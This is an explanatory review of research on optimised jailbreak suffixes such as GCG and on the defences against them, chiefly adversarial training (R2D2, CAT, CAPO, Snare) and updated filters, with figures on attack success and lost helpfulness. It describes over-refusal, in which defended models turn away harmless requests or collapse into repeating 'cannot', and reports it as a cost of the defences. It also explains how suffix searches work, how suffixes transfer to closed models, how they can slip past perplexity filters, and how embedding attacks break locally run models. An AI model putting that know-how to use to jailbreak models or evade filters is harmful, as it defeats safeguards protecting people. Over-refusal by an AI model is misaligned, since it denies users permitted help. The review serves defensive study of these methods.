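# Adversarial training and updated filters as defences against optimised jailbreak suffixes, and what they cost in helpfulness

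## Optimised jailbreak suffixes and the two defences built from them

An optimised jailbreak suffix is a string of text, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request so that a language model answers it instead of refusing. The string usually looks like gibberish to people. Andy Zou and three colleagues published the standard search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in July 2023, and defenders have since used such attacks to build two kinds of defence. Some use adversarial training, which trains the model further on the attacks until it refuses despite them. Others use a filter, a separate classifier or rule that checks prompts or replies and blocks those it flags as harmful, and they update it as new attacks appear. Either defence can make the system less helpful by causing it to turn away harmless requests too.

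### Tokens, embeddings and refusals

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the text before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define tokens as words or parts of words. In their example, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns the token "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. Each new token therefore depends on both the user's prompt and the reply so far. Suffix attacks rely heavily on the way earlier tokens in a reply affect later ones.

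The network converts each token into an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. Tokens with similar meanings lie close together. The vocabulary is finite, so only certain points correspond to real tokens, but a researcher with access to the network can feed it any point in between. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses these in-between points to generate attacks with little compute, although nobody could type such attacks into a chat window.

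A newly pretrained language model has no particular tendency to refuse to help with a crime, so developers add one in later stages of training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on instructions paired with good replies, including some illegal requests paired with polite refusals. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a request for someone's social security number. In preference alignment, a further stage, the training data contains two candidate replies to each prompt, and training makes the better one more probable. If the prompt asks how to embezzle money, a refusal should become more probable than a reply that starts by suggesting fake expense reports.

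Training makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after a harmful request, and those of a helpful answer very unlikely. Other text in the prompt can reverse this shift. Using such text on purpose is a jailbreak, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as a direct prompting attack meant to circumvent restrictions on a model's outputs. People write many jailbreaks by hand, for example by asking the model to play a character without scruples or by putting the request in a cipher. In a suffix attack, a computer generates the text instead.

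### What the search looks for

The attacker starts with a harmful request and an opening that a compliant reply might have, such as "Sure, here is a guide". The search then looks for the suffix that makes this opening as probable as possible. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, write the aim as a minimisation:

> choose the suffix *s*, out of all strings of *m* tokens, that minimises −log *p*(*y* | *x* ⊕ *s*)

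Here *x* is the harmful request, *y* is the affirmative opening, and *x* ⊕ *s* is the request with the suffix attached. The term *p*(*y* | *x* ⊕ *s*) is the probability that the model produces *y* given that prompt. It is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given everything before it. The negative logarithm turns a tiny probability into a large positive number, so minimising that number makes the opening as likely as possible.

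The attacker can optimise the suffix for the opening of the reply alone because the model continues from its own words. After "Sure, here is a guide", a guide is a far more natural continuation than an apology, so the attacker can leave the rest to ordinary text prediction.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token suffix has 10⁵⁰ possible values, too many to try them all. GCG instead uses the model's gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to small changes in the input, to estimate which token substitutions would lower the loss. It tests a sample of these on the model, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats the process from the improved suffix.

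Computing gradients requires the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, but keeping them private doesn't make a model safe. NIST notes that some suffixes are universal, meaning that one string works on many different requests, and that some transfer from the model they were found on to other models. An attacker can therefore search for a suffix on a freely downloadable model and try it on a closed one. Transfer also helps defenders, who can use attacks made on one model to protect another.

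### One attack, two uses

Attack artefacts are the things a successful attack leaves behind that a defender can learn from. They are the suffix, the full prompt that contains it and the harmful reply. If the attacker worked on embeddings instead of text, they also include the shifted embeddings.

Take an imaginary artefact: a request for help in forging a doctor's prescription, followed by a suffix that got the model to explain how.

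In adversarial training, the defender adds the full prompt, suffix included, to a training set and pairs it with the reply the model should have given, such as a short refusal. Training then adjusts the weights to make that refusal more probable. Fu and colleagues write the loss, the quantity training reduces, as −log *p*(refusal | *x* ⊕ *s*), averaged over the training set. This is the attacker's formula with a different target. If training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.01 to 0.9, its loss falls from about 4.6 to about 0.1 (using natural logarithms).

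Left to itself, this objective has a cheap solution, which is to refuse everything. So the standard recipe adds a second term, the utility loss, computed on ordinary questions paired with ordinary answers:

> total loss = *α* × adversarial loss + (1 − *α*) × utility loss

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1. At 1 only the refusals count, and at 0 the attacks have no influence. Every study of adversarial training with this objective has to choose a value in between and decide which ordinary questions go into the utility term. If those questions include none about medicines or prescriptions, little in the objective stops a model trained to refuse requests for forged prescriptions from also refusing a patient who asks how repeat prescriptions work. *Snare* (2026), which proposes another defence against suffix attacks, also makes preserving utility a formal requirement, and requires that attacks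 on the fine-tuned model either fail or remain traceable.

In static adversarial training, the defender collects the suffixes once, in advance. But the attacker found the suffix for the forged prescription by searching on the old weights, and can search again on the new ones after training. In dynamic adversarial training, the defender therefore regenerates the attacks as the model changes. One example is R2D2, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench* along with a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours. Dynamic training takes more computation than static training, because each search needs a good deal of computing time and memory.

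The second defender leaves the model unchanged and uses the same artefact to train a filter. The defender adds the prompt to the filter's training data with the label "harmful", alongside many prompts labelled "harmless". If the filter checks replies, the defender does the same with the forged-prescription instructions. The trained filter gives every new text a score, say between 0 and 1, and blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. The defender doesn't have to write a refusal, because the filter only classifies text. When it blocks something, the system shows the user a fixed message or ends the conversation.

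The filters NIST lists include simple ones, such as keyword rules and perplexity checks, as well as detectors built from language models. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a string of near-random tokens scores high. To avoid detection, attackers can search for suffixes that also have low perplexity. In dynamic filtering, defenders change the filter's rules, weights or threshold in response to new attacks.

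### Why the two fail differently

Mazeika and colleagues call adversarial training a model-level defence and filtering a system-level one. Much of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness follows from this distinction.

Adversarial training changes weights that the model uses for every answer, including cooking advice and computer code, so it can do damage on any subject. The damage may be a vaguer or less accurate answer, which is harder to notice than a refusal. If users complain, the developer has no setting to adjust and must go back to an earlier version or train the model again to undo the harm. However, the defence is part of the weights, so someone who downloads them also gets the refusals and must do some work to remove them, whereas a person running a model at home can leave a filter out.

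A filter doesn't change the answers to harmless requests that it lets through, so it reduces helpfulness only by blocking others. The operator can adjust its threshold in an afternoon, and lowering it stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. An attack that gets past the filter reaches a model that is as easy to jailbreak as before. Mazeika and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe another weakness of filters that read only replies. A jailbroken model can help its user evade them by writing the harmful answer in a code they don't recognise.

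Developers can combine the two defences. Suppose the trained model resists 90% of attacks and a filter catches 90%. If their failures were independent, only 1% of attacks would get through both. But they may well not be independent, since many filters are themselves language models, and NIST warns that detection systems can have correlated failures with the models they monitor. In the worst case, the same 10% of attacks defeats both layers and the filter adds nothing. The figure for a real system lies somewhere between these extremes, and developers can measure it only by attacking the complete system.

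### The basic measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues calculate it for a given behaviour by running *N* test prompts, scoring each reply 1 if it exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and taking the average. Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, followed the early practice of looking for set phrases, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of 29 strings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This rule counts nonsense as a success and a harmful answer containing the word "illegal" as a refusal. Mazeika and colleagues also found that changing only the maximum length of the model's reply could change the measured ASR by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and used a trained classifier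 to score the replies.

When researchers try several attacks, they often report the at-least-one ASR, the share of requests on which any of the attacks succeeds.

The compliance rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model answers. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, and it lowers the compliance rate. A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests, or in some studies harmless conversations, that it blocks or flags.

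In a hypothetical test, a developer has 50 harmful requests, each with a suffix, and 200 harmless ones. The developer runs them all on the original model, then on a version with adversarial training, then on the original model behind a filter.

| | Original model | After adversarial training | Original model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers obtained (ASR) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 3 of 50 (6%) |
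| Harmless requests answered (compliance rate) | 196 of 200 (98%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 191 of 200 (95.5%) |
| Harmless requests blocked by the filter (false-positive rate) | no filter | no filter | 5 of 200 (2.5%) |

The trained model refuses 20 harmless requests, 16 more than the original model. If a second attack succeeds on six harmful requests, including two that the first attack also succeeded on, the at-least-one attack success rate (ASR) is 8 of 50, or 16%, double the first attack's 8%.

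The filter's apparent advantage in this example depends on what share of requests are attacks. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 are attacks that would succeed without a filter, the filter should stop about 90 of them, since it stopped 27 of the 30 successful attacks in the test. At a false-positive rate of 2.5%, it would also block about 25,000 harmless requests, or about 280 for every attack it stops. That could be unacceptable in use, even though the rate seems small in a test.

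The compliance rate counts any answer, however poor, so it doesn't measure quality. To detect a loss of quality, researchers also need tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects.

### Where the evidence comes from

The evidence comes from three kinds of study. In training experiments, researchers fine-tune a model on attacks and compare its attack success rate (ASR) before and after, usually with models small enough for a university to train. Theoretical studies try to explain why such training should carry over to attacks the model wasn't trained on. They get exact results by analysing much simpler systems; Fu and colleagues, for instance, prove their theorem for a one-layer linear network that solves regression problems. Researchers measure helpfulness separately, by giving the trained models harmless requests and knowledge tests.

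Laboratory experiments test filters by updating them with observed attacks and checking whether they catch later ones. The experimenter knows which prompts are harmful because they chose them. Records of real traffic don't identify the harmful prompts, but they show what people ask and how often a filter interferes with their requests. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to break a system, and they can change their approach when the first attempt fails.

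## Experiments that train models on the suffixes themselves

In September 2023, soon after GCG appeared, Jain and colleagues tried adversarial training against it and got almost no protection. They fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's pretrained model, in its 7-billion-parameter version, on Alpaca, a dataset of mostly harmless instructions with answers. They replaced one training example in five with a harmful prompt and a refusal. People had written these prompts by hand while trying to break a chatbot, and none contained an optimised suffix.

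The model fine-tuned on Alpaca alone complied with 95% of harmful requests without a suffix and 96% with one. Mixing in the refusals changed those figures to 94% and 96%. The researchers also trained the finished Alpaca model on the mixture for another 500 steps, which gave 89% and 95%. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate fell from 48.5% to 45.0% when the refusals were mixed in and to 47.4% when the mixture was used only for the extra 500 steps.

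It is hard to learn much about suffixes from these results, because the models answered nearly every harmful request without any attack, and adding a suffix could hardly raise that rate. The training had failed to teach the models to refuse plain harmful requests, which is easier than teaching them to resist suffixes.

A harsher version of the training also lowered the probability of the harmful reply recorded for each prompt. The model then answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". The researchers cut the share of harmful prompts to 10% and then 5%, but the model repeated a single token in reply to almost everything, and they did not measure its robustness.

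Jain and colleagues used hand-written prompts because optimised ones took too much computation to produce. A single GCG string could take hours to find, even on several GPUs. In image recognition, where adversarial training had become the standard defence, one to five gradient computations are enough to produce an attack, so researchers can make new attacks at every training step. Jain and colleagues estimated that attacks like GCG need five to six orders of magnitude more computation.

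### The min-max objective

Adversarial training in its full form nests one optimisation inside another:

> min_θ E_x [ max_s −log p_θ(refusal | x ⊕ s) ]

Here θ is the model's weights and E_x is the average over harmful requests *x*. The inner max_s finds the suffix that makes a refusal least likely under the current weights. The outer min_θ adjusts the weights so that a refusal is likely even with that suffix. The defender adds the utility loss outside the brackets. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, training needs to be dynamic, so the amount of compute each search takes matters a great deal.

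Mazeika and colleagues credit the standard version of this defence to Madry and colleagues' 2017 work on image classifiers. In that work, the inner search covers only small changes that leave an image's content the same, and training makes the classifier's output less sensitive to them. A jailbreak suffix can be any string, so Mazeika and colleagues describe adversarial training for language models as restricting what the model can output, whatever the input.

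GCG only approximates the inner maximum, and its target is slightly different. It raises the probability of an affirmative opening such as "Sure" instead of lowering the probability of a refusal such as "I'm sorry". Raising the first usually lowers the second, because the probabilities of all possible openings sum to one.

The compromise that needs the least compute is to run the search once and train on the results. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes such an experiment, using the deliberately simple safety rule that the model must never output the word "purple". The researchers trained and evaluated each model on 30 GCG suffixes. Each suffix took about 12 hours to find on one A100, a data-centre GPU, so 30 would take about 360 GPU-hours.

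Training made new suffixes harder, but not impossible, to find. Against Llama 2 Chat, the best new suffix took twice as many search steps as the average suffix had taken before adversarial training. The ratio was more than four for another Llama model, but only a half for Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama. The comparison is rough because it compares a single best suffix with an average of 30.

### How R2D2 keeps the search going

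R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) searches for attack suffixes during training. Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG needed about 20 minutes on an A100 to produce one test case for a 7-billion-parameter model, which made it too slow to run a full search for each new attack. R2D2 therefore keeps old attacks and improves them a little at a time, an idea borrowed from faster methods for training image classifiers.

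They started from the pretrained version of Mistral 7B and a pool of 180 test cases. Each test case has a prompt, which GCG can alter, and a target, the harmful opening that GCG tries to obtain. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw 8 test cases at random from the pool.
2. Run five GCG search steps on each, using the model's current weights, and keep the improved prompts in the pool.
3. Compute two adversarial losses on these 8 prompts, and a utility loss on ordinary conversations from a dataset called UltraChat.
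4. Change the weights to reduce the sum of the three losses.
5. After every 50th step, reset a random fifth of the pool, or 36 test cases, so that the attacks stay varied.

The two adversarial losses are the "away" loss and the "toward" loss. With *t* for the harmful target and *x* for the whole prompt, including whatever GCG has added, they are:

> away loss = −log(1 − *p*(*t* | *x*))
>
> toward loss = −log *p*(refusal | *x*)

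The familiar toward loss trains the model to give one fixed refusal. The away loss directly lowers the probability of the harmful opening. It is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.9, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and only 0.01 when it is 0.01, so the loss has little effect once the opening is unlikely.

This may be part of the reason R2D2 didn't collapse as the harsher method of Jain and colleagues (2023) did. Their method lowered the logarithm of the harmful reply's probability, which has no lower limit. Training can therefore keep lowering it long after the reply has become practically impossible, damaging the model's other abilities. R2D2's utility loss term also helped keep the model usable, although the trained model still refused some harmless prompts.

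The whole run took 500 training steps, each with 8 × 5 = 40 search steps, for a total of 20,000. That averages about 111 search steps for each of the 180 places in the pool. The surviving prompts had gone through fewer because of the resets. If resets fall at random, the average prompt in the pool near the end of training had gone through about 50 search steps since it last started afresh.

Persistence saves computation because one training step changes the weights only slightly. If a prompt almost worked against the previous weights, a few more search steps can adapt it to the new ones. If Mazeika and colleagues had searched from scratch each time, they would have needed 8 × 500 = 4,000 full searches. At 20 minutes each, the attacks alone would have taken about 1,333 GPU-hours. The actual run, including training, took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

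The search still uses most of the computation. If each search step tries 500 candidate prompts, the formula in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) gives 8 × 5 × 501 = 20,040 forward passes (runs of the model on one text) for the search in each training step, while the away and toward losses together take 16.

### What R2D2 did and didn't stop

When they published the method in early 2024, Mazeika and colleagues reported an ASR of 5.9% under GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, which had been the most resistant open models in their tests. The table below uses their full results, which differ slightly. It also includes Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same pretrained Mistral model with much the same code but no adversarial training.

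| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | 62.5% | 4.9% | 21.2% | 11.3% |
| GCG, suffixes transferred from other models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 16.4% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% | 15.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% | 14.2% |
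| No attack, request alone | about 66% | 14.2% | 0.8% | 2.8% |

Averaged over the three GCG variants, the ASR was about 3.5% for R2D2, 24.5% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 19.2% for the 13B version. Mazeika and colleagues also tracked the loss and ASR as GCG ran. On Zephyr without adversarial training, the loss fell and the ASR rose, but on R2D2, GCG couldn't reach a low loss.

The protection was much weaker against attacks that don't resemble GCG. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to write jailbreaks in ordinary language and revise them after each failure. R2D2 lowered the ASR by about 11 percentage points for PAIR and about 6 for TAP. Against both, it did far worse than the Llama 2 models, which had conventional safety training. R2D2 protected against AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, better than against PAIR and TAP but less well than against GCG. Mazeika and colleagues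 concluded that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack to protect a model generally.

Any refusal training, with or without suffixes, would have produced some of R2D2's gain over Zephyr, because Zephyr complied with about two-thirds of the harmful requests even when nobody attacked it. The comparison with the Llama 2 models is fairer in this respect, since they already refused nearly all harmful requests made without an attack.

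In the last row of the table, the R2D2 model complied more often with the bare request (14.2%) than with the same request plus a GCG suffix (5.5%). The gap was wider for requests that refer to a supplied passage of text, where it complied with 48% of bare requests, 21% under ordinary GCG and none under transferred suffixes. One explanation is that the away and toward losses used only prompts that GCG had altered, so the model learned to refuse prompts that look like this. That would also fit its weakness against PAIR and TAP, whose prompts read like normal English.

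These models are old now, but researchers still use the method as a point of comparison. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compares its own defence with an R2D2-style baseline on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 3B and other models. The baseline trains in rounds, five for Llama and seven for Qwen, each with 1,000 training items, 80% of them attacks. The researchers had to lower the learning rate for Llama to stop its accuracy on ordinary inputs from collapsing, and Jain and colleagues had run into much the same problem.

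### Snare's decoys

R2D2 still runs a search at every training step. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026; later revised under the name *Snare*) avoids this by fine-tuning a model so that an attacker's search either gets stuck or ends in a suffix the defender can recognise.

The defender first picks a secret set of 100 trap tokens, all of them rare in ordinary text. For each harmful request, the training program generates a random suffix *S* and makes a second version, *S′*, in which trap tokens replace some of the originals. It then trains the model on both, with four losses that shape what an attacker would find. Write *J*(*s*) for the loss that the attacker tries to lower, −log *p*(*y* | *x* ⊕ *s*). The first trap loss is:

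> max(0, *J*(*S′*) − *J*(*S*) + 0.42)

This is zero only when the version with trap tokens looks better to the attacker than the random version by at least 0.42. A search that compares the two will therefore move towards the trap.

Another loss raises *J*(*S′*), so that the trap remains a poor attack. The two losses are compatible because the first depends only on the difference between *J*(*S*) and *J*(*S′*). Suppose *J* is 6 for the random suffix and 5 for the trap. The attacker sees progress, but the harmful opening still has a probability of only about 0.7%. Du and colleagues call this a deceptive local minimum, where the suffix is better than its neighbours but still doesn't work.

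The remaining two losses target the way particular attacks work. One adjusts the gradients GCG uses to choose token substitutions, so that a trap token ranks first. The other counters attacks that stop searching as soon as a reply contains no refusal phrase. After a trap suffix, it makes a harmless reply that isn't a refusal more likely than the harmful one, so the attack stops before it gets a harmful reply. When AutoDAN attacked the defended models, all the successes it recorded on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B were false, as were 96% of those on Vicuna 13B.

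Du and colleagues add a utility loss term, computed on ordinary instructions and answers. They do all training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds small matrices to them. Their added parameters make up about 0.1% of the model or less.

The defender traces an attack by computing the share of a prompt's tokens that belong to the trap set. Du and colleagues used harmless text to set the threshold, which came out at zero, so a single trap token is enough to flag a prompt.

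### How often Snare worked

Du and colleagues ran five suffix attacks on each of the three models, using 100 harmful requests per attack. In the abstract, they report an average ASR below 0.01% and a tracing rate of 87.9%. However, the average ASR in their results is 0.01 as a fraction, or about 1%. They also exclude from ASR every successful jailbreak that the defender can trace. With those included, 124 of the 1,500 attempts (8.3%) obtained a harmful answer. Without the defence the average was 53%, so the reduction is still large.

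The tracing rate needs similar care, because most of the traced jailbreaks came from one attack. Snare traced 109 of the 124 jailbreaks, including all 91 from Transfer, an attack designed to find suffixes that carry over between models. It traced only 18 of the 33 from the other four attacks, including 4 of the 9 from GCG. Most traced prompts also contained few trap tokens. When Du and colleagues required these tokens to make up more than 3% of the prompt, the tracing rate fell to 4%.

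Tracing doesn't stop the harmful answer unless the operator also blocks flagged prompts. Transfer still produced a harmful answer in about 30% of attempts, down from 69% without the defence. Blocking flagged prompts would make the defence a simple filter, and the operator would need to know how often it flags harmless text. On three sets of harmless questions and passages, Du and colleagues found that it flagged at most 0.38% for Qwen and Llama but between 3.3% and 6.4% for Vicuna, which splits text into tokens differently.

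The researchers trained the models on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and then measured the ASR on the same 100 requests with new suffixes. Some of the resistance may therefore come from training on those particular requests, and may not extend to others that an attacker could make.

Filters built from separate language models did as well as Snare in the same comparison. Two of them, given only the prompt, reduced the average attack success rate to 0.00 when rounded. But they added between 2 and 10 seconds per request and needed 15 to 29 gigabytes of memory. Snare added no noticeable delay and needed only about 16 megabytes, which is a stronger reason to use it than its attack success rate.

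### Its effect on ordinary tasks

Du and colleagues checked utility on three multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, which uses school science questions; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage; and MMLU.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, before and after | HellaSwag, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.6% → 78.4% | 59.8% → 59.0% | 71.8% → 70.2% |
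| Llama 3 8B | 70.0% → 76.2% | 58.0% → 58.3% | 64.7% → 64.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 8.8% → 26.2% | 60.4% → 57.9% | 54.6% → 50.4% |

Du and colleagues describe the changes as marginal. That is reasonable for Llama, but less so for Qwen, which lost 4.2 points on ARC-Challenge, or Vicuna, which lost the same amount on MMLU. Vicuna's apparent gain on ARC-Challenge is probably an artefact. Guessing would score about 25% on a test with four options, so Vicuna's initial score of 8.8% suggests a problem with the format of its answers. In a separate run on Qwen, they used 720 harmful requests instead of 100, and the model scored 72.7% on MMLU, slightly above the original. Training on more harmful requests therefore doesn't seem to cause the losses.

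None of these tests would reveal a model that had started refusing harmless requests in conversation.

### Whether the attackers knew

The five attacks in the main comparison were not adapted to the defence. Du and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows some or all of the trap tokens and avoids them. They used GCG on Qwen with 25 harmful requests. The ASR was zero at every level of knowledge, from 20% of the trap tokens to all of them. It stayed at zero when an attacker who knew all of them searched for eight times as long as usual.

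When the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, no suffix contained a trap token, so tracing was useless and only the difficulty of the search protected the model. That protection held, but the test was easy because GCG is a weak attack on Qwen. In another experiment, it succeeded on four of 25 requests (16%) without any defence. A drop from four successes to none is encouraging, but no successes in 25 tries is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

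That other experiment also casts some doubt on the explanation. Du and colleagues removed the four trap losses one at a time and then in pairs, and GCG failed on all 25 requests every time, so the resistance to attack didn't depend on any particular loss. Removing losses did reduce traceability, with the share of suffixes containing trap tokens falling from 24% to at most 12%. The experiment had no model with ordinary refusal training for comparison, so a few thousand steps of almost any safety training might have been enough to defeat GCG here.

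The adaptive attacker also kept the same search method and objective, changing only the permitted tokens and the length of the search. The strongest attack on the undefended Qwen was JSAA, a random search that needs no gradients and succeeded on 94% of requests. Du and colleagues didn't test a version of JSAA adapted to the trap tokens, but the unadapted version still got untraced harmful answers to 5% of requests from the defended model.

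## Experiments that train on perturbed embeddings and hidden states

R2D2 uses most of its computation for GCG's search through real tokens. An attack on the embeddings can instead follow the gradient directly, in steps of any size. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, by Sophie Xhonneux and four colleagues, builds a defence called CAT on this idea. CAT trains a model to refuse harmful requests after an attack has shifted the embeddings.

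### Ten steps inside a small ball

CAT's attack has no suffix. It takes a harmful request *x*, looks up the embedding of each token and adds a small shift δ to each one. It then improves the shifts ten times with this rule:

> new δ = old δ + step size × sign of the gradient of log *p*(*y* | *x* + δ)

Here *y* is the harmful reply the attacker wants. For each number in each embedding, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would make that reply more likely. The rule uses only the gradient's sign, so every number moves by the same amount in the direction that favours the attacker.

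Each shift has a maximum length ε, so each embedding stays inside a small ball around its original position. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings, 5% for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B and 7.5% for Zephyr 7B. Points inside these balls rarely match the embeddings of real tokens, so the experiment tested whether a model that resists perturbed embeddings also resists prompts that people can type.

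The training loss has the same three parts as R2D2's: a toward loss, an away loss and a utility loss. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's away loss, −log(1 − *p*), but couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. They instead lowered log *p*, as Jain and colleagues had done when their model started repeating single words, but added a cut-off. Once the away loss falls below −5 (for most of the models), training almost stops lowering it. In early experiments without this cut-off, the away loss tended to dominate and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The training data also had seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

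### A preference loss instead of utility data

The same researchers wanted a version that needs no ordinary conversations, since a utility dataset can itself change how a model answers unrelated questions. They called it continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO). It uses the same embedding attack but compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original:

> *h* = log [ *p*(refusal | *x* + δ) / *p*₀(refusal | *x*) ] − log [ *p*(*y* | *x* + δ) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*) ]
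>
> loss = (*h* − 1/(2*β*))²

Here *p*₀ denotes the original model's probabilities when it sees the request without the attack, and *h* measures how far training has shifted the balance from the harmful reply towards the refusal. With *β* at 0.25, the value used for Gemma 2B, the loss is zero when *h* is 2. If the refusal was 100 times as probable as the harmful reply under the original model, the loss reaches zero when the trained model's ratio under attack is about 740 (100 × e²), and it rises again if the ratio goes higher.

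This gives training a stopping point. A model that refuses everything would usually overshoot the target, so the loss discourages blanket refusal even though the training data contains no harmless requests.

### Resistance to attacks the models never saw

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models on the first 40 requests of the HarmBench test set, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of a model's attack success rate. They reported R2D2's attack success rate under PAIR as 40% in their text but 60% in their full results. The table uses the full results.

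| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none added | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | none added | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | none added | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
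| Zephyr 7B | none added | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | none added | 42.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% |

GCG became much less successful against every model, although none had been trained on suffixes. The results for PAIR were less consistent. CAT made no difference to PAIR's success on Phi-3-Mini and only a small difference on Mistral.

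A control experiment shows that the embedding attacks caused the improvement. The researchers trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's loss but without shifting any embeddings. The ASR under GCG fell by 2.5 points for Gemma and rose by 2.5 points for Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request each. With the attacks, it had fallen by 52.5 points for Gemma and 25 points for Phi-3-Mini. A single large step seems to be enough, since Gemma's ASR still fell by 62.5 points when the researchers trained with one attack step instead of ten.

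The models most resistant to embedding attacks were also the most resistant to GCG, with a reported correlation of 0.99 between the two losses. This is weak evidence because all the models were versions of Gemma, and the p-value of 0.0075 suggests there were only four of them.

When Xhonneux and colleagues put no limit on how far the attack could move the embeddings, it broke every model they checked. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can use the same kind of attack.

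Later work has examined how well training on embedding attacks can replace training on text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why training on embedding attacks also protects against text attacks. *SecPO* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for prompt injection, a related problem in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Training Llama 3.1 8B with six kinds of embedding attack gave ASRs between 2.2% and 7.0%, compared with 1.8% for training on fixed text attacks. The embedding attacks optimised ten extra embeddings instead of shifting those of the request, so this is not a direct test of CAT, but it shows that training on embedding attacks, the less compute-intensive method, can give weaker protection.

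### How much computing it saves

Xhonneux and colleagues measured how much computation training takes by counting forward passes through the model, which compute probabilities, and backward passes, which compute gradients. One R2D2 attack takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, compared with 10 of each for CAT. By their count, R2D2's full training takes 165,632,000 passes.

The headline figure of a 299-fold saving matches CAPO, which took 552,960 passes. CAT took 234,000, which would make the saving about 708-fold. CAPO takes more passes because every item in its training batches is an attack, while most items in CAT's are ordinary conversations.

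The saving in GPU time is far smaller. *MIXAT* (2025), which proposes a later defence, reports that training Zephyr 7B with CAT took 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s. That is about 13 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of R2D2's 128. The paper estimates the cost at $20, compared with $192 for R2D2.

The two counts differ widely, partly because of different assumptions about R2D2. The count of 165 million assumes 2,000 training steps with 32 harmful prompts each, whereas Mazeika and colleagues described 500 steps with 8 prompts each. Putting their numbers into the same formula gives roughly 10 million passes, a little over 40 times CAT's total.

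The rest probably comes from treating all passes as equal. GCG's forward passes are independent, so a GPU can run hundreds of candidates together, and it doesn't need to keep the intermediate results that a backward pass requires. CAT's ten steps have to run in sequence, and each includes a backward pass. The tenfold figure is more useful to a developer deciding whether to use the method, because developers pay for GPU-hours, but it compares runs by different groups.

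### Attacks on the hidden layers

A language model passes each token's embedding through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 2 7B). Each layer reads the token's hidden state, a list of numbers, and adds its results to it. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attacked these hidden states as well as the embeddings. They reasoned that later layers represent more abstract features of a text, so an attack there might reach the source of a harmful behaviour more directly than a change to the input.

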